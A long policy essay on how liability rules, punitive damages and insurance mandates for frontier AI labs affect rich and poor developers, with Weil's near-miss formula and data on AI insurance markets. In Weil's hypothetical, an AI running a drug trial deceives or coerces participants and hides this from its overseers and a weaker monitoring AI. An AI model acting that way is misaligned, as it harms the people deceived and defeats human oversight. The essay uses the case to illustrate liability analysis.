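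Shavell (2005) finds that the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement when premiums are fair and insurers can observe care. His proof starts from the best asset threshold and sets the insurance requirement so that the premium equals that threshold, which means the same people are too poor to enter. People with somewhat more money now have to insure, so they take more care and give up activities that do more harm than good, while the richest behave as before.

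Requiring insurance for the full harm can still work less well than a low minimum-asset requirement if it shuts out many people who, like the blasting contractor with $8,000, can't pay the premium in advance. Shavell considers full insurance the best rule for firms that can borrow against their expected profits, provided that insurers can observe how much care the firms take. To borrow this way, a frontier lab would have to convince a lender that those profits were likely, which may be difficult before it has trained the model.

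When insurers can't observe care, either rule may be better, and Shavell gives an example of each. In the first, with his figures put in thousands of dollars, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, whatever anyone does to prevent it. Two-thirds of people would gain $5,000 from it and the rest would gain $15,000. Since the expected harm is $10,000, only the second group should take part. An asset threshold must be $50,000 to keep out the first group, because anyone with less expects to lose under $5,000 and would still take part. That threshold also excludes people who would gain $15,000 but own less than $50,000. Full insurance costs $10,000, which deters everyone in the first group and admits everyone in the second who can pay the premium.

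Asset requirements work better than insurance requirements when insurance would weaken the incentive to take care. In Shavell's other example, spending $2,490 on care cuts the chance of $100,000 of harm from 15% to 10%. Someone with $50,000 will spend it, because it reduces his expected loss by $2,500, but someone with $20,000 won't. An asset threshold of $50,000 therefore admits only people who take care. To deter all the careless people, an insurance requirement would have to be at least $86,660, and the person with $50,000 would then need a policy too. After paying the premium, he would have only about $46,340 left to lose. Care would then save him about $2,320, which is less than it costs, so he would stop taking it.

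The margins in that example are tiny because Shavell only needed to show that such a case is possible. Still, if AI insurers can't judge safety work, an insurance mandate could make a moderately wealthy lab less careful than an asset requirement would.

### Future profits, reputation and founders' motives

The simple model includes only a firm's current assets, but owners also lose its future profits if it goes bankrupt. Suppose investors value the poorer lab at $10 billion because of the profits they expect, although a court could seize only $1 billion. An accident that destroyed the company would cost its owners $10 billion, so they would make the same choices as the richer lab. Van ’t Veld and colleagues account for future profits by measuring a firm's wealth by its market value. Small firms still have the advantage in their simplest case, because competition keeps that value down to the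 cost of the firm's capital.

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. According to Trout, its assets at the time were probably mostly intangible property and the skills of its staff. Such a valuation gives the owners something to protect, but the company might not be able to compensate many victims, since employees can leave if it goes bankrupt.

Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing the company can make owners more or less careful, depending on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If the main threat is damages, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If the main threat is poor profits, it may take even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because safety spending brings bankruptcy closer. Trout thinks many AI startups are in the second position, because falling behind competitors is a more immediate threat to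 them than a rare catastrophe.

Trout also doubts that money explains enough of what AI companies do. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident. Both men have described the arrival of more advanced AI as a matter of humanity's survival. This intuition led Trout to revise his earlier view that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem. Using company finances from mid-2025, he concluded that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion in damages, but many startups probably could not. A larger harm could make even the largest companies judgment-proof.

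Reputation gives a lab another reason to take care, mainly when an accident would harm its customers, who can buy elsewhere if they think a product is unsafe. Shavell argues that insurance and asset requirements are usually undesirable in that case, because customers already consider the risk when they buy. His argument depends on how well customers understand the risk. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his 1986 analysis to young companies that sell AI legal services. One systematic error could harm thousands of users and cost far more than the company owns, and many of these companies also limit their liability by contract. People who need legal advice may find it hard to judge the risk of such an error or the effect of those limits.

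People who never bought a lab's product have less influence over the lab than its customers do. A serious accident could still damage the lab's reputation, but Trout expects some of that damage to fall on the whole AI industry. Because the lab would bear only part of the damage, it has too little reason to prevent the accident.

The model also treats a firm's assets as fixed, but a firm can raise more capital, which Shavell considers a reason to set asset requirements higher. It can also put assets beyond a court's reach, as shipowners did by placing each oil tanker in a separate company. One remedy he discusses is to make a parent company or lender liable too, which gives the parent or lender a reason to insist on care if it can observe what the firm does.

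A lab's beliefs about risk can matter as much as its wealth. If the richer lab in the example thought the chance of an accident was 0.2% instead of 2%, it would expect to pay $20 million, skip the safety work and enter, as the poorer lab does. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show that a tax meant to make developers pay for expected harm fails when developers' beliefs about risk differ and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. In an earlier version, they also identified limited liability as an obstacle. They propose that a regulator decide whether a system needs a restricted trial first, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

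An accurately priced premium could correct that optimism. But if a mandate lets companies rely on their own assets instead of buying insurance, only the poorer lab has to pay a premium, and the richer lab can act on its own estimate of the risk.

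## What would near-miss punitive damages do to a rich lab and a poor one?

Weil proposes near-miss punitive damages to address the risk of catastrophes so large that nobody could collect damages afterwards. A developer would pay them earlier, when its system does limited harm in a way that reveals the larger danger.

### From a small harm to a large award

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human overseers and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total.

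The people who deployed the system didn't want this, and they couldn't have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

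Punitive damages in this plan address only harms too large for compensatory damages to cover. Weil's paper sets that threshold at $1 trillion, far above the $10 billion or so that he believes is the limit of existing insurance policies. In the AXRP interview, he suggests starting with a low threshold and letting developers raise it. If a company showed that it could buy $100 billion of insurance, compensatory damages would address any harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would be based only on the risk of larger harms.

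Weil gives the full calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In simplified notation, each claimant receives

*N × (c / C) × (e / E)*.

*N* is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer decided to train or deploy the system, which is $2 billion in the example. The claimant's loss is *c*, and *C* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so *c / C* is the claimant's share. In the last fraction, *e* measures how much preventing the small harm would also help to prevent the large one. It is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E* is the average of *e* across all the compensable harm.

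Suppose the system also injured 100 other people by misreading a dosage table, causing another $10 million in losses. Correcting that fault would do little to make the system honest, so let *e* be 0.2 for these people and 1 for the participants it deceived. The average *e* is then 0.6. Of the $2 billion, the deceived participants would receive about $1.67 billion and the others about $330 million.

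To estimate *N*, Weil suggests testing the model on each route to catastrophe that experts can identify. One set of tests would estimate whether the model could take that route, and another how likely it would be to take it. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum, because there may be routes nobody tested. The accident can help experts choose which routes to examine, but it shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk, since the developer didn't know about the accident when it made its decision.

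For human extinction, the sum also depends on how the law values a life. In almost every American state, damages for a death leave out what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil says that this rule, taken literally, would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, and he wants statutes to change it. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, eight billion deaths would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify an award of $80 billion.

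### What the two labs would pay

Suppose two uninsured labs, one worth $100 billion and the other $500 million, could each have deployed the trial system. The award, including compensation, is $2.01 billion. The richer lab pays all of it and loses about 2% of its assets. The poorer lab pays $500 million, about a quarter of the award, and goes bankrupt.

The amount each lab expected to pay beforehand depends on how likely such a case was, and Weil gives no figure for that in the example. If the chance was 4%, the richer lab expected to pay about $80 million and the poorer lab $20 million. Either lab would have been exposing the world to $2 billion of expected harm.

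An award of $2 billion is too small unless the near miss was certain to happen. The formula corrects for this if *C* is the harm expected beforehand. A 4% chance of $10 million in harm is an expected harm of $400,000. Dividing by $400,000 instead of $10 million raises the total award to $50 billion. A 4% chance of paying $50 billion costs a developer $2 billion on average, which matches the risk. Weil's essay suggests measuring *C* by the harm the system actually did, which removes this correction.

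| Damages in the near-miss case | Total award | Lab with $100 billion pays | Lab with $500 million pays | Richer lab expects beforehand | Poorer lab expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Punitive damages limited to nine times compensation | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $4 million | $4 million |
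| Punitive damages of $2 billion | $2.01 billion | $2.01 billion | $500 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Punitive damages of $50 billion | $50.01 billion | $50.01 billion | $500 million | $2 billion | $20 million |

Punitive damages give the poorer lab more reason to be careful, because they raise its expected bill from $400,000 to $20 million. Awards above $500 million don't strengthen that incentive.

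### What American law allows

Most near misses would not qualify for punitive damages today, because the claimant must show malice or recklessness. Some might qualify, since Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended the release of a dangerous model by saying that it had been unable to reduce the risk. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop the malice or recklessness requirement, partly because the change would affect far more than AI. Courts also haven't adopted the economists' formula for punitive damages, despite decades of argument for it. A state legislature could remove the requirement, but Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost always limit liability when they change tort law.

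The size of the award is another problem, because American courts limit how large punitive damages can be relative to compensation under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The $2 billion is 200 times the compensation, and the $50 billion is 5,000 times. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), however, the U.S. Supreme Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, a law firm's account of the case, quotes an example from the Court that resembles a near miss, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

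That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the company in the case had acted in bad faith and the Supreme Court has since become stricter. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), it said that a court judging the size of an award may weigh potential harm to the claimant but not to others. Most victims of the catastrophe Weil describes would have had no connection to the drug trial. Weil hopes that a statute warning developers in advance would satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice, but a warning wouldn't make those victims claimants.

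If courts limited punitive damages to nine times compensation, the trial participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages. Both labs could pay that, so both would have the same expected bill of $4 million. The limit would remove the poor lab's advantage, but also nearly all the pressure on both labs to prevent a catastrophe.

### If nobody can insure the award

Several states, including California and New York, forbid insurers to cover a company's own punitive damages, on the ground that punishment should fall on the wrongdoer. Others, such as Delaware, allow it. The ban matters little to the richer lab, which can pay the $2 billion itself. The poorer lab can insure the $10 million of compensation but not the punitive damages, so it remains as judgment-proof as before, and no insurer charges it in advance for the risk of catastrophe. An owner who wanted to protect the company could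 not buy an ordinary policy against punitive damages, although some large companies get around the bans with offshore policies.

The ban on insuring punitive damages would become a barrier to entry if the law also made each lab prove that it could pay them. Insurance would not count as proof, so a lab would need $2 billion of its own, and the insurance mandate would in effect be an asset requirement. Weil's plan therefore needs an exemption from the ban. A good argument for one is that his punitive damages charge labs for taking risks, whether or not they did anything wrong.

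With an exemption, a fair premium for the $2 billion award would be $80 million, which the poorer lab might be able to pay. For the $50 billion award, the premium would be $2 billion, four times what the lab owns. The policy would also have to be five times as large as any Weil believes exists.

### Would the threat make labs safer?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that near-miss punitive damages would lead developers to invest in safety. He expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be improvised and to vary widely, and suggests that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment. He proposes that the government charge fees for the risk instead.

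Weil replies that juries already put a dollar value on pain and suffering, with help from each side's experts, and that any policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of its size. The jury at least has a particular system and failure to study. He also argues that errors do little damage if juries aren't biased in one direction, but this is true only of a lab that can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose half of all juries awarded no punitive damages and the other half awarded $4 billion. The richer lab would still pay $2 billion on average. The poorer lab would pay about $250 million on average, instead of the $500 million it would lose if every jury awarded $2 billion.

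A more basic problem is that there may be too few near misses. In Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview, Weil considers a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion when the most anyone can insure is $1 trillion. Near misses would then have to be ten times as likely as the catastrophe for punitive damages to cover the whole risk. For an uninsured lab, the limit is what it owns. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the lab with $100 billion also needs a ratio of ten to one, but the lab with $500 million needs 2,000 to one. Since the chance of catastrophe is 0.2%, the poorer lab's chance of a near miss would have to be 400%, which is impossible, so no award can make it expect to pay the full $2 billion of expected harm.

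Weil says near misses don't have to be common. They may never happen, provided that developers expect them and take precautions. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that expectation more reasonable. Partial pressure may also be enough where safety is cheap. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled that Anthropic had cut dangerous biological answers by at least 90% with a filter that raised computing costs by a mid-single-digit percentage.

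The plan is weakest against a system that is capable and patient enough to avoid visible harm until it can cause great harm. Weil answers that some systems will act too early and fail, or will have goals too narrow to make waiting worthwhile. He concedes that the plan would achieve little if near misses were barely more likely than catastrophes. In that case, a regulator would need the power to ask a court to block a system.

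Labs might also eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits while leaving the large risk in place. Weil relies on the formula to prevent this, and it does so for the richer lab. If that lab halves the chance of a near miss without making catastrophe less likely, the punitive award doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion, so the lab saves almost nothing. If the lab halves the chance of catastrophe instead, the award falls to $25 billion and the lab saves $1 billion on average.

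The poorer lab has the opposite incentive. It has a reason to fix problems that might get it sued, but little reason to fix others. Halving the chance of a near miss saves it $10 million, even if catastrophe remains just as likely, while halving the chance of catastrophe saves it nothing in near-miss damages, because an award of $25 billion would bankrupt it as surely as one of $50 billion.

### The effect on entry

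On their own, near-miss punitive damages would mainly burden rich labs. If courts awarded the full $50 billion, the poorer lab would expect to pay $20 million and the richer lab $2 billion, so only the poorer lab would take on a project that earned $100 million before damages. Weil describes his plan as "relatively hostile to the incumbent big players", and thinks this helps to answer the accusation that AI safety is a ploy by large companies to avoid competition. The rule might also bring in more small labs, because a rich company could save nearly $2 billion in expected damages by leaving a risky deployment to a thinly funded partner, unless a court could make the rich company pay for harm the partner caused.

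Punitive damages would do more harm to the poorer lab after an accident. It could survive a $10 million compensation claim, but not punitive damages of $2 billion. If future profits made the company worth $10 billion to its owners, a 4% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $400 million, twenty times what a court could expect to collect. A promising startup might therefore stay out of the market, while a lab with poor prospects and few assets would enter anyway, unless the law required it to show beforehand that it could pay.

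## Will insurers sell catastrophe cover for frontier AI?

A young lab that had to prove it could pay for a catastrophe would need an insurer, because it couldn't pay out of its own assets. Insurers do sell cover to frontier developers, but mainly for ordinary business risks and in amounts far below the losses that worry Weil and Trout. There may be no insurer willing to sell a catastrophe policy of a billion dollars or more.

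### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how often they occur, how large they are on average, how large they could become, and whether the customer knows much more about them than the insurer does. Two concern the market, where premiums must be adequate and policy limits acceptable. The last two require that the insurance be legal and fit public policy.

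The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025. It found that generative AI failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. Two of the failed criteria were the largest possible loss and the gap in knowledge between customer and insurer. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. An insurer needs both to estimate expected claims, and has little data on either for AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that most of their answers rested on opinion.

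To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, which cost 812 Canadian dollars, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because an insurer can price chatbot mistakes and copyright claims separately. But Trout finds virtually no loss data or relevant case law that insurers could use to price catastrophes.

Correlated claims are a separate problem that more data would not solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a modest reserve is enough. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and a single defect in it would trigger every claim at once. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million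 a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs the whole $1 billion at hand. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs about $50 million a year, five times the expected claims.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. In a mild case involving ordinary software, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world in 2024 and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, by the estimates Trout cites.

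The knowledge gap is probably widest for frontier developers. *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by people who considered founding such a company, rejects frontier labs as customers because they are mostly large enough to do without outside insurance and understand the risk much better than an insurer would.

None of this makes frontier AI uninsurable in principle. Trout points out that insurability depends heavily on how much risk insurers are willing to take. They refused to cover nuclear plants in the 1950s and largely stopped covering terrorism after 2001, but offered cover in both cases once governments intervened.

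### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have so far restricted cover mainly for companies that use AI, not for the few that train frontier models. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 1, 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed broader wording to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a policyholder could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved.

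State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to do so, according to CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed such requests in 2026. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that in September the market was still split and most policy wording did not mention AI. By November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

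CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate insurance, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates how far insurers have withdrawn from AI risk, because many of those combinations wouldn't be covered even if AI weren't involved. An employment policy, for example, doesn't pay for patent infringement.

A policy that never mentions AI probably won't pay for a catastrophe, though it may well pay for a chatbot's error, because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single error, often at much less than the policy's total limit.

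Some insurers do sell AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Several startups sell AI policies, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. But CSIS puts the highest limits on these new products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even $50 million is only a twentieth of the $1 billion in property damage that would trigger the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

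The exclusions could hurt a small developer even if no law required it to carry insurance. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. A customer might accept Google's assets as security in place of a policy, but it would have less reason to accept a startup's.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. This is the best-known figure for a frontier developer's insurance, but their sources disagreed about the amount, as Semafor noted, so it is best read as an upper estimate. That amount equals 0.5% of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors by then. OpenAI and Anthropic also had conventional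 business insurance, and both were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

Anthropic's insurance has since fallen short of covering its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The policy may have had a low limit or excluded that kind of claim. Either way, the settlement was much smaller than the catastrophic losses considered in the liability proposals.

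Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). This is weak evidence by itself, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong. But it agrees with what Aon, which earns money by arranging such policies, told the *Financial Times* a year earlier about the lack of insurance capacity for companies that build frontier models.

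Developers also protect themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the amount it paid in the previous twelve months. This shields OpenAI from much of the cost if one defect harms thousands of its customers, though it and other developers promise to cover customers' intellectual property claims. Most victims of a catastrophe would have signed no contract, so the limit wouldn't apply to them.

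### The price of a few hundred million dollars

Trout talked to insurers about what they would charge frontier developers for catastrophe cover. He concluded that a few major insurers might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of it, for roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million, with insurers either refusing outright or charging more than 10% for a policy with so many exclusions that it would be worth little.

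| Type of cover | Typical premium, as a share of the policy limit | Premium for $300 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber insurance | 0.05% to 0.5% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
| Professional liability for technology companies | 0.3% to 3% | $900,000 to $9 million |
| Catastrophe cover for a frontier developer (Trout's estimate) | 6% to 10% | $18 million to $30 million |

These estimates come from conversations rather than from prices anyone has paid. Trout's employer could gain from a mandate, although he says the company did not fund the research. His ceiling of about $500 million is at least consistent with the $300 million reported for OpenAI.

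In the example of the shared model, a 1% annual chance of paying the full limit, plus a 5% charge for capital, gives a premium of about 6%. Most of that premium is loading, the amount charged on top of expected losses, so a 6% premium doesn't mean that insurers expect a catastrophe every 17 years.

Catastrophe cover for frontier AI is scarce partly because there are few customers to share the risk. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in the figures Trout uses, and they write policies in the low billions for airlines and nuclear operators, but that surplus also has to support all their other policies. If one insurer sold five developers $500 million of cover each at an annual premium of 6%, it would collect $150 million a year, and one full claim would use up more than three years of those premiums.

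Prices could also change suddenly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. If AI policies ran for a year, as liability policies commonly do, an accident at one lab could leave a careful competitor unable to renew. A company with enough assets to meet the mandate without insurance could keep operating.

### What happened with cyber insurance

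Governments once hoped that insurers would make computer networks safer. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. They expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to reward customers who adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but mostly failed to produce the safety benefits.

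They first explain that insurers relied on long questionnaires because inspecting a large company's network takes time and expertise. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry. Premiums therefore gave companies little incentive to improve their security, because they would pay about the same afterward.

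Experience didn't fix this, because companies kept many attacks quiet and attackers changed their methods, which made old data a poor guide. Insurers sometimes avoided gathering details of an incident because a claimant's lawyers might obtain them. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry and led to steep premium increases. Many insurers also excluded the worst cases, such as state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure.

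Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because a frontier model's safety is even harder to assess than a network's security. They would rather have governments directly require incident reports, audits and tests.

Pricing by revenue would have a mixed effect on entry. A newcomer couldn't earn a discount by being careful. But a lab with few customers can train a model as dangerous as a rich competitor's, and an insurer that looked mainly at revenue would undercharge that lab. Entry would then be easier than the lab's risk justified, if any insurer would sell it a policy.

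Trout accepts much of this history but thinks Schwarcz and Wolff draw too pessimistic a conclusion from it. He says cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on some controls that every customer must have. An insurer can insist on a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. It can also test an AI system by attacking it, which is cheap compared with stress-testing a reactor. Even crude premiums, he adds, discourage reckless expansion.

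Trout also points out that in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out 32.4% of their cyber premiums in claims, below the 40% to 60% they usually aim for. He blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which moved office staff onto poorly protected home connections. That is little reassurance, because insurers have to survive correlated claims whatever causes them. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep cyber insurance profitable. The insurers' results are therefore good evidence that they can price ordinary attacks, but provide little evidence about losses the policies didn't cover.

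His nuclear example is closer to frontier AI. A 1981 study used nuclear insurers' premiums to infer that they expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. That may partly reflect caution, because an insurer that charges extra for uncertainty will appear to expect more accidents. The example still suggests that insurers can put a usable price on a rare disaster when they knowingly cover it.

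Weil puts more weight on liability law. Before Schwarcz and Wolff's article appeared, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance could be useful but probably wouldn't work without liability. A company has little reason to insure against harm it won't have to pay for. The specialist assessments in Weil's 2026 plan would also avoid the questionnaire problem, at least in theory.

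The size of the policies makes inspection by insurers more plausible for frontier AI than it was for cyber insurance. At typical rates, a business pays between $500 and $5,000 for $1 million of cyber cover, which is too little to pay for an engineer to inspect its network. A premium of $18 million would pay for a team of engineers. The insurer would still have to find them, and Trout says nearly all the relevant experts work in the AI industry.

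The most optimistic forecast is in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, where Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect worries about the insurability of AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies cover some AI liability without naming it, and they predict that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion American business. They are probably right about everyday errors by chatbots and agents, but the cyber precedent is less encouraging for catastrophe cover. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and Trout finds that the vast majority of cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some catastrophes.

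### When the law requires a policy that nobody sells

Cutting off insurance can stop much of a trade, as it did with Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry insurance against spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil, and Iran's exports plummeted without a naval blockade.

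The sanctions were meant to have that effect, but a legislature could cause a similar stoppage by accident. Trout suggests that a catastrophe mandate should require at least about $2 billion of cover. If insurers will sell only $500 million, and the law accepts only a policy from an outside insurer, no developer can comply, however rich or careful. If the law also counts a developer's own assets, each developer needs $1.5 billion in assets to cover the rest.

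| Cover the law requires | What insurers would probably sell | Who can comply if only outside insurance counts | Who can comply if own assets also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, catastrophes excluded | the full amount, from several competing insurers | any lab that can pay the premium | any lab that can pay the premium or has $100 million |
| $300 million, catastrophes included | the full amount, for $18 million to $30 million | any lab that can pay the premium | any lab that can pay the premium or has $300 million |
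| $2 billion, catastrophes included | about $500 million | nobody | labs with about $1.5 billion |
| $10 billion, catastrophes included | about $500 million | nobody | labs with about $9.5 billion |

A mandate below about $500 million therefore excludes labs that can't afford the premium. Above that amount, the duty to insure becomes an asset requirement, which Shavell found to be the worse rule when insurers can observe care and charge fair premiums. The lab with $1 billion in the earlier example would not meet a $2 billion requirement, even if its project was safe and profitable enough to cover a doubled premium. It could meet a lower requirement, but Trout expects insurers to compete for a $100 million mandate largely because they could exclude the catastrophes that the mandate is meant to cover.

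Trout thinks a legal duty to buy cover would guarantee demand and so encourage insurers to offer more. He doesn't think they would offer enough to meet a requirement to carry billions in cover unless the industry formed its own insurer or the government forced existing insurers to take part. He says stopping all AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory".

Weil's 2024 proposal would allow some development to be halted, which someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to continue might welcome. But a mandate can separate safer developers from less safe ones only if insurers assess each one individually. If an insurer rejects the whole industry because it has five possible customers and no loss data, it hasn't found any of them unsafe. The labs that continued would be those rich enough to do so without an insurer's approval, and no outside insurer would be checking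 their work.

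## What would the cover cost, and which developers could pay?

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest a price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, so $2 billion of catastrophe cover would cost a frontier developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic spends about that much on computing every two or three days. For a new lab, the annual premium might equal or exceed the cost of the final training run of its first frontier model.

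### Premiums at four limits

| Cover required | Yearly premium at 6% | Yearly premium at 10% | Do insurers sell this much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $6 million | $10 million | yes |
| $500 million | $30 million | $50 million | about the most they would sell |
| $2 billion | $120 million | $200 million | no, extrapolated |
| $10 billion | $600 million | $1 billion | no, extrapolated |

The last two rows apply today's rates to policies that nobody offers, so they are rough estimates. In most kinds of insurance, the second billion of cover costs less than the first because fewer claims reach it. That discount would probably be small here, since an AI catastrophe that used up the first billion would likely use up the second too. The price could be higher than the table shows, because insurers would be risking more of their capital on a handful of customers.

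A lab could not lower its premium much by being careful. In the earlier example of a 6% premium, 1% paid for expected claims and 5% for the insurer's capital. If a lab halved its chance of a catastrophe, even a perfectly informed insurer would cut the rate only to 5.5%, saving the lab $10 million on a $120 million premium. The $100 million charge for keeping $2 billion available would be nearly the same for a safe newcomer as for a reckless one.

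### What the developers have

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September, based on the company's amended filing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion of cash and short-term investments in the original filing, and computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter. The public share sale then raised about $91.6 billion, and a private sale to seven technology companies another $26.0 billion, before expenses (Anthropic, 2026). The cash, investments and sale proceeds total roughly $240 billion, less whatever the company has spent since the summer.

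OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that revenue had not grown by the end of November. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances, reports that OpenAI expects its spending to exceed what it takes in by $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year.

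The next table shows the premium for $2 billion of cover ($120 million to $200 million) as a percentage of each amount. Anthropic's yearly figures are four times those for its latest reported quarter.

| Developer | Revenue per year | Cash, recent funding or value | Computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (each) | over $100 billion in 2025 (under 0.2%) | net assets over $100 billion in 2025 (under 0.2%) | no separate figure for AI models |
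| Anthropic | about $68 billion (0.2%–0.3%) | about $240 billion in cash (under 0.1%) | about $22 billion (0.5%–0.9%) |
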